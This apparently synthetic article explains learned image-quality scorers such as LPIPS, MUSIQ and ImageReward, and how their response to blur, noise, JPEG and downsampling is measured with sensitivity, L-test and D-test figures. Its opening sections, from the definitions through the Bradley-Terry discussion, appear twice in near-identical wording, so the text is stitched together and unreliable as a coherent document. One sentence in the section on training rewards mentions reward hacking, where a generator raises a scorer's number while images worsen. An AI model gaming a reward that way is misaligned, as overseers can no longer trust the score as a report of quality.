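# How learned image-quality scorers respond to blur, noise and other degradations

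## Learned quality scorers and common image degradations

A learned image-quality scorer is a neural network that gives an image a number meant to represent its quality or how much people would like it. Researchers build these networks because human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, and simple pixel comparisons match human judgement badly. The usual pixel comparison is mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between the pixels of a damaged image and those of the original. *Quantifying Visual Image Quality* (Duanmu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) shows one photograph damaged in seven ways, including stretched contrast, JPEG compression and blur, each tuned to a mean squared error of about 300. The quality of the seven copies differs drastically. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) points out that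 blur can change how a picture looks a great deal while barely changing the squared error.

A degradation is a defined operation that damages an image, such as blur or compression, and its severity level sets how strong the damage is. One would expect a good scorer to give a blurrier copy a worse score. Whether it does depends partly on its inputs and partly on what its makers trained it to predict.

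### Three kinds of scorer

A full-reference metric takes in two images, the damaged one and its undamaged original, and returns a number for the difference between them. LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), the metric that Zhang and colleagues introduced, starts by passing both images through a network already trained to recognise objects, such as AlexNet or VGG. At several depths this network produces a grid of feature vectors, one for each location, whose entries measure how strongly various visual patterns are present there. LPIPS scales every vector to unit length, subtracts the damaged image's vector from the original's, multiplies each entry by a learned weight and squares the result. It then sums over the entries, averages over locations and adds up the layers:

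$$d(x,x_0)=\sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l}\sum_{h,w}\left\lVert w_l\odot(\hat y^{\,l}_{hw}-\hat y^{\,l}_{0,hw})\right\rVert_2^2$$

Here $x$ is the original, $x_0$ the damaged copy, $\hat y^{\,l}$ and $\hat y^{\,l}_0$ their scaled features at layer $l$, $H_l$ and $W_l$ the height and width of the grid, and $w_l$ the learned weights. Two identical images get 0, and lower is better. The version that leaves the recognition network frozen adds only 1,472 learned weights to VGG. DISTS is a later metric of the same kind.

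A no-reference metric scores an image without comparing it to an original, which is often unavailable, as with a phone photograph or a picture generated from a text prompt. One such metric, MUSIQ (Ke, Wang and colleagues, 2021), keeps the image at its full size and adds two shrunken copies, with longer sides of 224 and 384 pixels. It cuts all three into patches of 32 by 32 pixels. A small convolutional network turns each patch into a vector of 384 numbers, to which MUSIQ adds one learned vector for the patch's position and another for the version of the image it came from. MUSIQ puts an extra "classification token" at the front of this sequence and passes it all through a 14-layer Transformer, a network in which every element of a sequence can draw on every other. A final layer converts the output at the extra token into a single score.

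The full-size copy matters for the study of degradations. Many earlier scorers resized or cropped every image to a fixed shape, and Ke and colleagues object that this alters the quality to be measured. Shrinking an image removes fine detail, as mild blur does, so a shrunken copy lacks some of the evidence a scorer needs to detect that blur.

A preference reward model usually takes in an image and the prompt that produced it, and learns from human choices between generated images. ImageReward (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) builds on BLIP, a network trained on images and their captions. BLIP extracts features from the image and the prompt, cross-attention combines them, and a small network on top reduces the result to one number. PickScore and HPSv2 are simpler. They adapt CLIP, another network trained on images and captions, and use the similarity between CLIP's vectors for the image and the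 prompt. HPSv3 (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) instead uses Qwen2-VL, a much more capable vision-language model, again with a small network on top.

A preference reward model combines several judgments into one score. ImageReward's annotators rated how well each image fitted its prompt, how good it looked and whether it was harmful, and then ranked the images overall. They may well have ranked a blurred image whose subject matched the prompt above a sharp one whose subject didn't.

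### Two ways of training, and what the score means

The older way to train a scorer is regression on human ratings. A panel rates each image, the average becomes its mean opinion score, and training adjusts the network until its output is close to that average. MUSIQ minimises the absolute difference between the two on three of its four datasets. Duanmu and colleagues show that if ratings follow a bell curve around the true quality, the most likely parameters are the ones that fit the mean opinion scores by least squares. The resulting score estimates the average rating that this panel would have given the image on this rating scale.

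It is less clear how accurate the estimate is for images outside the rated set. A typical controlled rating study covers at most a few thousand images, made from a few dozen originals, while a single image has hundreds of thousands of pixels that can vary. Collections of ordinary photographs are larger (KonIQ-10k, one of MUSIQ's training sets, has ten thousand), but they still cover a tiny fraction of possible images.

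The second recipe asks people only which of two images they prefer. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, supplies the link between choices and scores. *Alignment of Diffusion Model and Flow Matching for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), a survey, writes it for a prompt $c$, a preferred image $x_w$ and a rejected image $x_l$ in this way:

$$P(x_w \succ x_l \mid c)=\frac{e^{r(x_w,c)}}{e^{r(x_w,c)}+e^{r(x_l,c)}}=\sigma\big(r(x_w,c)-r(x_l,c)\big)$$

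where $r$ is the score and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Training minimises the average of

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x_w,c)-r(x_l,c)\big)$$

over all the recorded choices, which pushes the preferred image's score above the other's. Equal scores predict an even split. A lead of one point predicts that 73% of choices go to the higher-scoring image, and a lead of two points predicts 88%.

The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 100 to the score of every image for one prompt changes no predicted choice. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, concludes that the raw score of such a model should not be read as an absolute utility. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) seems to contradict this by saying that these models give absolute quality assessments, suitable for thresholds and filtering. I think the formula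 suggests that the two are talking about different things, since the model can score an image on its own, but its training does not fix the zero point, which may differ from one prompt to the next.

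## Learned quality scorers and common image degradations

A learned image-quality scorer is a neural network that estimates, as a single number, an image's quality or how much people would like it. Researchers build these networks because human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, and simple pixel arithmetic matches human judgement poorly. The usual pixel measure, mean squared error, is the average of the squared pixel-by-pixel differences between a damaged image and its original. *Quantifying Visual Image Quality* (Duanmu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) shows one photograph damaged in seven ways, including contrast stretching, JPEG compression and blur, each adjusted to a mean squared error of about 300. The copies differ drastically in quality even though their error is the same. Blur in particular can change a picture a great deal to the eye while barely changing the squared error, as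 *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) points out.

A degradation is a defined operation that damages an image, such as blur or compression. Its severity level sets how strong the damage is. A good scorer should give a blurrier copy a worse score, but whether it does depends partly on its inputs and partly on what its makers trained it to predict.

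### Three kinds of scorer

A full-reference metric takes in two images, the damaged one and its undamaged original, and returns a number for the difference between them. LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), the metric that Zhang and colleagues introduced, starts by passing both images through a network already trained to recognise objects, such as AlexNet or VGG. At several depths this network produces a grid of feature vectors, one for each location, whose entries measure how strongly various visual patterns are present there. LPIPS scales every vector to unit length, subtracts the damaged image's vector from the original's, multiplies each entry by a learned weight and squares the result. It then sums over the entries, averages over locations and adds up the layers:

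$$d(x,x_0)=\sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l}\sum_{h,w}\left\lVert w_l\odot(\hat y^{\,l}_{hw}-\hat y^{\,l}_{0,hw})\right\rVert_2^2$$

Here $x$ is the original, $x_0$ the damaged copy, $\hat y^{\,l}$ and $\hat y^{\,l}_0$ their scaled features at layer $l$, $H_l$ and $W_l$ the height and width of the grid, and $w_l$ the learned weights. Two identical images get 0, and lower is better. The version that leaves the recognition network frozen learns only 1,472 weights on top of VGG. DISTS is a later metric of the same kind.

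A no-reference metric scores an image without comparing it to an original. Often no original exists, as with a photo from a stranger's phone or an image generated from a text prompt. One such metric, MUSIQ (Ke, Wang and colleagues, 2021), keeps the image at full size and adds two smaller copies, with longer sides of 224 and 384 pixels. It cuts all three into patches of 32 by 32 pixels. A small convolutional network turns each patch into a vector of 384 numbers, and MUSIQ adds one learned vector for the patch's position and another for the copy it came from. MUSIQ then puts an extra "classification token" at the front of the sequence and passes it all through a 14-layer Transformer, a network in which every element of a sequence can use information from every other. A final layer converts the output at the extra token into a single score.

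The full-size copy matters for studying degradations. Many earlier scorers resized or cropped every image to a fixed shape, and Ke and colleagues object that this step itself alters the quality being measured. Shrinking an image removes fine detail, as mild blur does, so a scorer given only a shrunken copy has less evidence for judging blur in the original.

A preference reward model usually takes in an image and the prompt that produced it, and is trained on human choices between generated images. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) builds on BLIP, a network trained on images and their captions. BLIP extracts features from the image and the prompt, cross-attention combines them, and a small network on top reduces the result to one number. PickScore and HPSv2 are simpler. They adapt CLIP, another image-and-caption network, and use the similarity between its vectors for the image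 and the text as the score. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) uses a newer vision-language model, Qwen2-VL, again with a small network on top.

A preference reward model's score combines several criteria. ImageReward's annotators rated how well each image fitted its prompt, how good it looked and whether it was harmful, and then ranked the images overall. Annotators following such instructions can rank a blurred image of the right subject above a sharp image of the wrong one.

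### Two ways of training, and what the score means

The older training method is regression on human ratings. A panel rates each image, and the network learns to predict the average rating, called the mean opinion score. MUSIQ's training minimises measures such as the absolute difference between the predicted and actual scores. Duanmu and colleagues note that if ratings follow a bell curve around the model's prediction, the most likely parameters are the ones that fit the mean opinion scores by least squares. The network's score estimates the average rating that this panel would have given the image on this rating scale.

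It is less clear how well the estimate holds for images outside the rated set. A typical controlled rating study covers at most a few thousand images, made from a few dozen originals, while an image has hundreds of thousands of pixels that can vary. Collections of ordinary photographs are larger (KonIQ-10k, one of MUSIQ's training sets, has ten thousand), but they still cover a tiny fraction of possible images.

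The second recipe asks people only which of two images they prefer. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, supplies the link between choices and scores. *Alignment of Diffusion Model and Flow Matching for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), a survey, gives the standard form for a prompt $c$, a preferred image $x_w$ and a rejected image $x_l$:

$$P(x_w \succ x_l \mid c)=\frac{e^{r(x_w,c)}}{e^{r(x_w,c)}+e^{r(x_l,c)}}=\sigma\big(r(x_w,c)-r(x_l,c)\big)$$

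where $r$ is the score and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Training minimises the average of

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x_w,c)-r(x_l,c)\big)$$

over all the recorded choices, which pushes the preferred image's score above the other's. Equal scores predict an even split. A lead of one point predicts that 73% of choices go to the higher-scoring image, and a lead of two points predicts 88%.

Only the difference between two scores enters the formula, so adding 100 to the score of every image for one prompt changes no predicted choice. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, concludes that the raw score of such a model should not be read as an absolute utility. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) seems to contradict this when it says that these models give absolute quality assessments, suitable for thresholds and filtering. The disagreement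 is mostly about wording. A model of this type can score an image on its own, but its training doesn't fix where zero lies, and that point may differ between prompts.

LPIPS fits neither recipe exactly. Zhang and colleagues showed people an image patch and two distorted versions of it, and asked which version was closer to the original. They then trained a small auxiliary network to predict the answer from the two LPIPS distances. The labels are choices, as in the second recipe, but they reflect similarity to the original rather than preference.

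Scorers differ in how directly their training covers blur and noise. The LPIPS data consist of deliberately damaged patches, and the 20 basic distortions include blur, several kinds of noise and JPEG compression. MUSIQ's technical-quality datasets contain real photographs with the faults they already had. The preference datasets mostly pair different images made for the same prompt and seldom pair a sharp image with a blurred copy, so a preference reward model probably learned any response to blur indirectly.

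Some evidence suggests that absolute ratings carry information that pairwise choices lack. The *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026), on Alibaba's image generator, describes training one reward model on pairwise choices and another on absolute ratings, then training a generator against each. The generator trained against the ratings-based model produced images with finer texture and fewer artefacts. The report attributes this to the labels, because a rating records how good an image is, while a choice records only which image is better. This evidence is only suggestive, because the published comparison is a figure of sample images.

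Different scorers use different scales, so a drop of 0.1 may be trivial on one and large on another. ImageReward's averages for six generators ranged from −1.24 to 0.26, based on 1,000 images per generator made from real users' prompts. The generator Kolors averages 10.55 on HPSv3. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a PickScore of 23.31 for one trained generator and an aesthetic score of 6.24 for another.

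Even a single scorer's values shift with the prompts. Among six generators, Openjourney had the highest average ImageReward score on user prompts, 0.26, but ranked third on captions from the MS-COCO image collection, with −0.05. DALL-E 2 rose from third place with 0.21 on the user prompts to first with 0.54 on the captions. Any comparison of how strongly two scorers react to blur therefore has to measure each scorer's change relative to its ordinary variation between images.

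### Four common degradations

Researchers who want damaged images in quantity usually make them from clean ones. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Real-ESRGAN*, give the classical recipe from work on super-resolution, the task of producing a larger, more detailed image from a small or damaged one:

$$x=\big[(y\circledast k)\downarrow_s+\,n\big]_{\mathrm{JPEG}(q)}$$

Read from the inside out, the formula blurs a clean image $y$ with a kernel $k$, shrinks it by a factor $s$, adds noise $n$ and compresses the result at quality $q$. Each step can also be applied on its own.

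**Gaussian blur** replaces every pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. The weights follow a bell curve,

$$k(i,j)=\frac{1}{N}\exp\!\left(-\frac{i^2+j^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $i$ and $j$ count pixels from the centre and $N$ makes the weights sum to one. The width $\sigma$ sets the severity. Blur removes fine texture and softens edges, leaves a smooth sky almost as it was, and adds no new pattern. Real camera blur often has a different shape, which is why Wang and colleagues also use other kernels.

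**Additive Gaussian noise** adds a random number to every pixel value, $x=y+n$ with $n\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$. Here $\sigma$ is a spread of brightness values, not the width of a blur. Independent draws for red, green and blue produce coloured speckle, while one shared draw produces grey grain. Noise adds fine detail that does not belong to the scene, and its visibility depends on the picture. In an example from Duanmu and colleagues, uniform noise stands out on a face but is partly hidden by the pattern of a scarf.

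**JPEG compression** first separates brightness from colour and stores the colour at lower resolution. It then divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, uses the discrete cosine transform to rewrite each block as a sum of wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern to a coarse step. The rounding discards weak, mostly fine patterns, and it can leave visible block edges because each block is rounded separately. It also commonly causes ringing, a set of faint false edges beside the true ones. The quality factor $q$ runs from 0 to 100, and a lower value means stronger compression. *Designing a Practical Degradation Model for Deep Blind Image Super-Resolution* (2021) reports no obvious artefacts above 90.

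**Downsampling** divides an image's width and height by a factor $s$. A factor of 4 leaves one pixel for every sixteen, and enlarging the image again does not restore the lost detail. Some resizing methods give a soft result, while others give an over-sharp one with bright or dark fringes along the edges.

The settings of these four operations do not match. Liao, Weng and colleagues (2025) used the following ranges in *Learning Ordinal Degradation Representations with Textual Priors for Diffusion-Based Blind Image Super-Resolution*.

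| Degradation | Setting | Range | Damage grows as the setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | kernel width σ | 0.1 to 4.0 | rises |
| Gaussian noise | standard deviation σ | 1 to 40 | rises |
| JPEG compression | quality factor q | 30 to 95 | falls |
| Downsampling | scale factor s | 1.1 to 7.0 | rises |

JPEG settings are easy to misread because, by the usual convention, a lower quality factor means harsher compression. *CURE* (2026), a paper on image restoration, makes "half-degraded" training images by halving each setting. Halving σ makes blur or noise milder, but halving the quality factor makes JPEG compression harsher.

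Equal steps in a setting also don't look equal to the eye. Liao and colleagues deal with this by defining a setting's severity as the average LPIPS distance between clean images and their damaged copies. This puts blur and JPEG on one scale, and the distance rises almost steadily as blur increases or the JPEG quality factor falls. Using this scale to test scorers would be circular, because LPIPS is itself a scorer and the others would be measured against it. The older approach is to use a few fixed levels. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) applies each type of damage at five severities. Its images are saved as JPEGs, so the noisy ones are slightly compressed too.

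### What people use scorers for

The simplest use of learned scorers is comparing image generators. Xu and colleagues compared ImageReward with human rankings of images from six generators. Its average scores on user prompts put the generators in the same order as the human ranking, while CLIP's similarity score had a Spearman correlation of 0.60 with that ranking (Spearman correlation measures agreement between two orderings, from −1 to 1). The comparison covered only six generators, and the researchers did the ranking themselves.

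Users can also choose among samples with a scorer, for example by generating 64 images for a prompt and keeping those with the highest scores. In human comparisons of images picked from sets of 9, 25 and 64, ImageReward's picks beat random ones 77% of the time on average. Ma and colleagues use HPSv3 to select first the best generator for a prompt and then the best image in each batch.

The same team used an aesthetic scorer to filter photographs they had collected from the internet. They kept the top 10% within each category, 57,759 images in all, because subjects such as products normally score lower, and a single threshold would have removed whole subjects along with the bad photographs.

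The fourth use is as a training reward. The generator makes several images for a prompt, a scorer gives each one a number, and an algorithm adjusts the generator's parameters to make images like the high-scoring ones more likely and images like the low-scoring ones less likely. Repeating this many times raises the average score, while the scorer usually stays fixed.

*Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) trains a generator in this way with PickScore as the reward. Its algorithm subtracts the average score of a group of images from each image's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. This removes the effect of an arbitrary zero and unit, so the lack of a common scale does no harm here. But when all the images in a group score nearly alike, the division magnifies the small differences that remain, including any that come from slight blur or grain. *ImageReward* uses a more direct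 method, which computes how the score would change with each parameter of the generator and adjusts the parameters accordingly.

In the first three uses, the images exist before anyone scores them. A scorer used as a training reward influences which images the generator produces, and the score may rise while people judge the images to be getting worse, a failure known as reward hacking. Liu and colleagues therefore also measured their generator's images with four scorers other than PickScore, including ImageReward and the no-reference metric DeQA.

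## How sensitivity and monotonic tracking are defined and measured

A learned scorer can respond badly to blur in several ways. Its score may barely change, or it may rise with slight blur and fall only as the blur increases. The score may also fall steadily for every photograph while the scorer still ranks different photographs in an order that people would reject. Each fault needs its own measurement, and most published tests detect only one of them.

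### Definitions

Write $q_{i,k}$ for the score of image $i$ at severity level $k$, with level 0 for the undamaged original and higher scores for better images. (A metric such as LPIPS, where lower is better, needs a minus sign first.)

Sensitivity is how much the score changes relative to its ordinary variation between images. A simple version divides the average drop over $S$ images by the standard deviation of the originals' scores:

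$$s_k=\frac{\frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S}\,(q_{i,0}-q_{i,k})}{\mathrm{SD}_i(q_{i,0})}$$

A value of 1 means that the damage lowers the score by one standard deviation of the original photographs' scores. The formula is undefined for full-reference metrics, because every original matches itself perfectly and gets the same score, which makes the denominator zero. For those metrics, the spread of scores among images damaged at the same level can be the denominator instead.

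Monotonic tracking means that the score never rises as the damage to one image grows:

$$q_{i,0}\ge q_{i,1}\ge q_{i,2}\ge\dots$$

A scorer that gave every image 50 would satisfy this, so tracking is worth little without some sensitivity.

Agreement with human ratings is usually measured by the Spearman correlation between the scorer's outputs and the mean opinion scores over a whole collection of images. This correlation reflects how the scorer ranks different pictures as well as different versions of the same picture.

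None of these properties guarantees another. A scorer that rewards fine detail of any kind would be very sensitive to noise, because added noise would raise its score sharply, but it would neither track the damage nor match human ratings. A second scorer might measure average brightness and make a tiny deduction for blur. Its score would fall with every increase in blur, but only by a tiny amount, and it would not match human ratings. A third, driven by exposure and colour, could match human ratings well on photographs that are nearly all in focus, yet it might give a blurred copy almost the same score as the original, sometimes slightly higher and sometimes slightly lower.

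### Two scorers on one photograph

Suppose two scorers rate the same photograph at five severity levels.

| Severity level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer A | 70 | 69.9 | 69.8 | 69.7 | 69.6 |
| Scorer B | 70 | 72 | 60 | 45 | 30 |

The usual summary is the Spearman correlation between severity and score, computed for each image on its own. Rank the $n$ severity levels from low to high, rank the scores from low to high, and let $d_k$ be the difference between the two ranks at level $k$. If there are no ties,

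$$\rho_i=1-\frac{6\sum_k d_k^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

With five levels, the denominator is 120. Scorer A's ranks are 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 against severity ranks of 1 to 5, so the squared differences add up to 40 and the correlation is $1-240/120=-1$, the best possible result for a quality score. Scorer B's ranks are 4, 5, 3, 2, 1, so the squared differences add up to 38 and the correlation is −0.9.

A is the better scorer by this measure, but its score changes by only 0.4 points in total. If the scores of undamaged photographs have a standard deviation of 10 points on both scorers, sensitivity at level 4 is 0.04 for A and 4 for B. In a comparison of two image generators, differences in subject matter would hide a change as small as A's. However, B scores the slightly damaged copy two points above the original, so anyone who uses it to keep the highest-scoring version will keep the damaged one.

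Other correlation coefficients don't solve the problem because they don't measure the size of the response either. Making A's drop a hundred times larger would change none of them. Kendall's coefficient is the number of pairs of levels in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. It is −1 for A and −0.8 for B. Pearson's coefficient, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line, is −1 for A and −0.95 for B.

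Including the original in the list can also change the correlation. Without the original (level 0), Scorer B's scores are 72, 60, 45 and 30, and its correlation is a perfect −1.

### Ranking tests on large collections

The listwise ranking consistency test, or L-test, applies the per-image correlation to a whole database. *dipIQ* (2019), which introduces a no-reference metric of the same name, gives the formula for $S$ originals, $K$ types of degradation and several severity levels of each:

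$$L=\frac{1}{SK}\sum_{i=1}^{S}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\mathrm{SRCC}(\mathbf l_{ij},\mathbf q_{ij})$$

The vector $\mathbf l_{ij}$ lists the severity levels for image $i$ and degradation $j$, $\mathbf q_{ij}$ lists the scores, and SRCC is the Spearman correlation. In published results, the scores are oriented so that an SRCC of 1 means perfect monotonic tracking.

The test is attractive because it needs no human ratings. *Blind Image Quality Assessment Using A Deep Bilinear Convolutional Neural Network* (2019) gives this as the reason for using it on very large databases, which would cost too much to have rated. The usual choice is the Waterloo Exploration Database, which has 4,744 original images and 94,880 copies degraded by blur, noise, JPEG compression or JPEG2000 compression, at five levels each.

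As defined, the L-test compares damaged copies only with one another, so it would miss Scorer B's fault. Mukherjee, Valenzise and Cheng (2019) included the original in their test, described in *Potential of deep features for opinion-unaware, distortion-unaware, no-reference image quality assessment*. They damaged 20 images with blur, noise and JPEG2000 compression at five levels, then correlated the scores with the damage level, counting the original as level 0. Their own neural scorer had an average correlation of 0.92. Of three older no-reference metrics built on hand-designed image statistics, PIQE reached 0.94, NIQE 0.89 and BRISQUE 0.75. BRISQUE scored much higher, 0.9772, on the Waterloo L-test. The L-test's omission of the original is one possible reason for the gap, but the two experiments also used different images and settings.

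Many reversals can occur even when the L value is close to 1. With five levels, swapping two neighbours lowers a sequence's correlation by 0.1. If every error were a single swap of this kind, NIQE's L value of 0.9885 would imply a reversal in about one sequence out of nine. *ER-IQA* (2021) lists an L value of 0.9448 for DB-CNN, a neural no-reference metric, which would imply a reversal in more than half of the sequences. Strict monotonic tracking allows no reversals. The share of sequences with any reversal and the size of the largest reversal would be more informative than an average correlation.

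A companion test comes closer to measuring sensitivity. The D-test takes the scores of all originals and all damaged copies and looks for the threshold $T$ that best separates the two groups:

$$D=\max_T\ \tfrac12\Big(\Pr(q>T\mid\text{original})+\Pr(q\le T\mid\text{damaged})\Big)$$

A scorer that does not respond to the damage gets about 0.5. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, $D=\Phi(s/2)$, where $s$ is the sensitivity defined above and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. At level 4, Scorer A would get 0.51 and Scorer B 0.98. The published test mixes all levels and types of degradation, so success on heavy damage can offset failures on mild damage. The test is also uninformative for full-reference metrics, which get a perfect 1 because an original always matches itself.

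Some scorers rank differently on the two tests. *dipIQ* reports that QAC, an older metric, separates originals from damaged copies better than NIQE does (0.9226 against 0.9109) but orders the severity levels much worse (0.8699 against 0.9885). Of the nine metrics in *ER-IQA*, DB-CNN has the highest D value, 0.9402, and the lowest L value.

Good tracking doesn't ensure agreement with people either. *Comprehensive Evaluation of No-Reference Image Quality Assessment Algorithms on KADID-10k Database* (Varga, 2020) reports that NIQE has a Spearman correlation of only 0.309 with human ratings on KADID-10k, a database of artificially damaged images. Part of the reason is that KADID-10k contains 25 types of damage, including colour and brightness changes that the Waterloo database lacks. A scorer can also rank blurred images correctly among themselves, and noisy images likewise, while putting every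 noisy image above every blurred one. The L-test can't detect this because it never compares blurred images with noisy ones.

In a milder case of the opposite pattern, NIQE tracked severity better than BRISQUE in both ranking experiments but agreed slightly less with human ratings on CSIQ, another rated database (0.883 against 0.909).

Ranking can also be tested for metrics that compare whole sets of images. Napolitano and Nguyen (2026), in *Gram-MMD*, damaged 50 photographs in 20 ways at 10 levels. They expected the distance from a set of clean photographs to grow at every level, and used the average Spearman and Kendall correlations to choose among 780 configurations of their metric. This test can miss errors on individual images, because the distance for the whole set can grow even when several of its photographs change in the wrong direction. Because the test helped select the metric,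 a high result on it is not independent evidence that the metric is good.

### Severity levels are not equal steps

All these tests take the numbering of the severity levels as given. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, checked this numbering. They applied existing implementations with five levels each to photographs from the COCO collection and measured the average distance from the original using LPIPS, PSNR and SSIM. PSNR expresses mean squared error on a logarithmic scale, in decibels, and a lower value means more damage. SSIM compares local brightness, contrast and structure without any learned parts.

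The average LPIPS distances below come from ImageNet-C, the set of corruptions that established the five-level convention.

| Degradation | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | 0.171 | 0.316 | 0.402 | 0.462 | 0.544 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.329 | 0.419 | 0.513 | 0.595 | 0.664 |
| JPEG compression | 0.215 | 0.258 | 0.286 | 0.354 | 0.416 |
| Elastic transform | 0.424 | 0.511 | 0.207 | 0.332 | 0.404 |

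For blur, the step from the original to level 1 is almost three times as large as the step from level 3 to level 4. PSNR is similarly uneven, falling 3.3 decibels between levels 1 and 2 and 0.9 between levels 3 and 4. JPEG reaches half of its total distance from the original at level 1. Noise at level 1 is slightly farther from the original than blur at level 2.

The elastic transform, which warps the image, does not always get more severe as its level rises. Level 3 is milder than level 1 on both LPIPS and PSNR. Across the five levels, the Spearman correlation between level and average LPIPS distance is −0.5, whereas it would be 1 if the distance increased at every level. A scorer that judged these images correctly could therefore fail the test because of the level labels.

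The measures can also give conflicting results for a single increase in degradation level. As pixelation increases, the LPIPS distance from the original rises steadily from 0.108 to 0.340, but by SSIM, the image is slightly closer to the original at level 4 than at level 3.

Two implementations of a degradation with the same name may differ more from each other than two severity levels of one implementation do. Becker and colleagues compared the ImageNet-C blur with the "Gaussian blur" used by ARNIQA, a no-reference metric. At level 1, the ARNIQA version leaves the image effectively unchanged, with an LPIPS distance of 0.000. Its level 3, at 0.161, roughly matches level 1 of the ImageNet-C version. The SSIM figures are hard to reconcile, because at level 5 the SSIM loss is 0.393 in one version and 0.032 in the other, although the PSNR values are within a decibel. LPIPS and PSNR are therefore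 the safer basis for this comparison. A few other values look like measurement errors, such as a PSNR of 0.5 decibels for ARNIQA's strongest JPEG setting, which is far below what compression normally produces.

Spearman correlation uses only the order of the levels, so uneven steps between them don't change it directly, but they do change how hard the test is. A scorer confuses levels that are close together more easily than levels that are far apart, so the same scorer may get different L values on two schedules. The effect on sensitivity is worse, because "the drop at level 3" has no common meaning across degradations. Since level numbers have no fixed unit, it helps to plot the score against measured distance, as long as LPIPS isn't the only measure of distance.

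### What pooling does to a correlation

Most published correlations between scorers' outputs and human ratings are computed over all the images in a database. A database such as KADID-10k contains both barely damaged and severely damaged images. A scorer that tells these apart gets a high correlation even if it can't rank the barely damaged images correctly.

A simple calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that human ratings fall into $g$ equally large bands that never overlap, one for each severity level. Suppose also that a scorer always identifies the right band but orders the images within a band at random. Over many images its Spearman correlation with the ratings is

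$$\rho=1-\frac{1}{g^2}$$

because that is the share of the variation in ranks that lies between bands. With five bands the result is 0.96, although the correlation inside every band is zero. Real ratings overlap between levels, so the effect is usually smaller.

Varga published both kinds of figure for KADID-10k, a dataset of 10,125 damaged images made by applying 25 degradations at five levels to 81 originals. He trained the learning-based scorers on about 80% of the images and tested them on the rest, keeping all versions of an original in the same set. He averaged the results over 100 random splits. The table gives Pearson correlations with the human ratings.

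| Scorer | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | All levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRISQUE | 0.071 | 0.148 | 0.198 | 0.339 | 0.441 | 0.383 |
| SCORER | 0.490 | 0.742 | 0.806 | 0.844 | 0.787 | 0.855 |
| MultiGAP-GPR | 0.424 | 0.577 | 0.730 | 0.825 | 0.889 | 0.820 |

SCORER uses small patches around interest points, and MultiGAP-GPR uses features from a pretrained neural network. BRISQUE's pooled figure is more than five times its figure at level 1, and SCORER's pooled figure is higher than its figure at any single level. The pooled column does not show that all these methods perform worst on mild damage, which matters most when someone compares two good images.

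These results are from 2020 and are not a guide to current scorers. Human ratings probably vary less at level 1, which lowers the correlation even for a good scorer. That can't fully explain BRISQUE's result, since SCORER reached 0.490 at the same level. The figures for each level are also calculated across different pictures and types of damage at one nominal level. At level 1, they measure agreement with people on mildly damaged images, and a scorer could do badly there while still tracking blur on each image separately.

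Pooling can also make a scorer look worse when its scores are correlated with severity rather than with human ratings. Suppose the two scorers from the example also score a second photograph, and all of its scores are 10 points lower. Scorer A has a correlation of −1 on each photograph, but pooling the ten scores gives −0.49. Scorer B's correlation only changes from −0.9 to −0.89. B now ranks above A because the gap between the photographs is much larger than A's response to severity. A pooled correlation with severity therefore partly measures sensitivity.

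This probably explains some odd results in *Lost in Visual Translation* (Tiwari, Subrahmanyam and colleagues, 2026), a paper on reconstructing pictures from brain recordings. Tiwari and colleagues damaged photographs in six ways at four levels and correlated several metrics with severity. The correlation for mean squared error was 0.968 for noise but only 0.738 for blur and 0.612 for JPEG. On the Waterloo database, PSNR, which orders images exactly as squared error does, has an L value of 1.0000. Tiwari and colleagues' formula contains no average over images, and the pattern is consistent with pooling. Noise of a fixed strength causes almost the same squared error in any picture, while the error from blur or JPEG depends on how much fine detail the picture had.

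Their results also show that tracking depends on both the scorer and the degradation, so a single average over degradations can hide large differences. A simple comparison of edges correlated at 0.960 with downsampling but at −0.607 with fading colour, meaning its score tended to improve as the colour faded.

Reporting a correlation for each subset is a partial remedy. *APEX* (2026), which proposes a metric for comparing sets of images, collects ratings on a 1-to-5 scale for combinations of dataset, degradation and severity. Besides the pooled correlation, it computes one for each of five datasets and looks at the variance between them, which would expose a metric that works on natural photographs but fails on satellite or medical images. However, it has only 900 ratings for 142 combinations, with a median of four each and some with only one, which is too few to order neighbouring severity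 levels with much confidence.

### Does more damage always mean lower quality?

The L-test assumes that quality falls as the level rises, for every type of degradation. Duanmu and colleagues doubt that this is always true, and name rotation and contrast change as possible exceptions. If the assumption is wrong, a scorer that agrees perfectly with people will fail the test.

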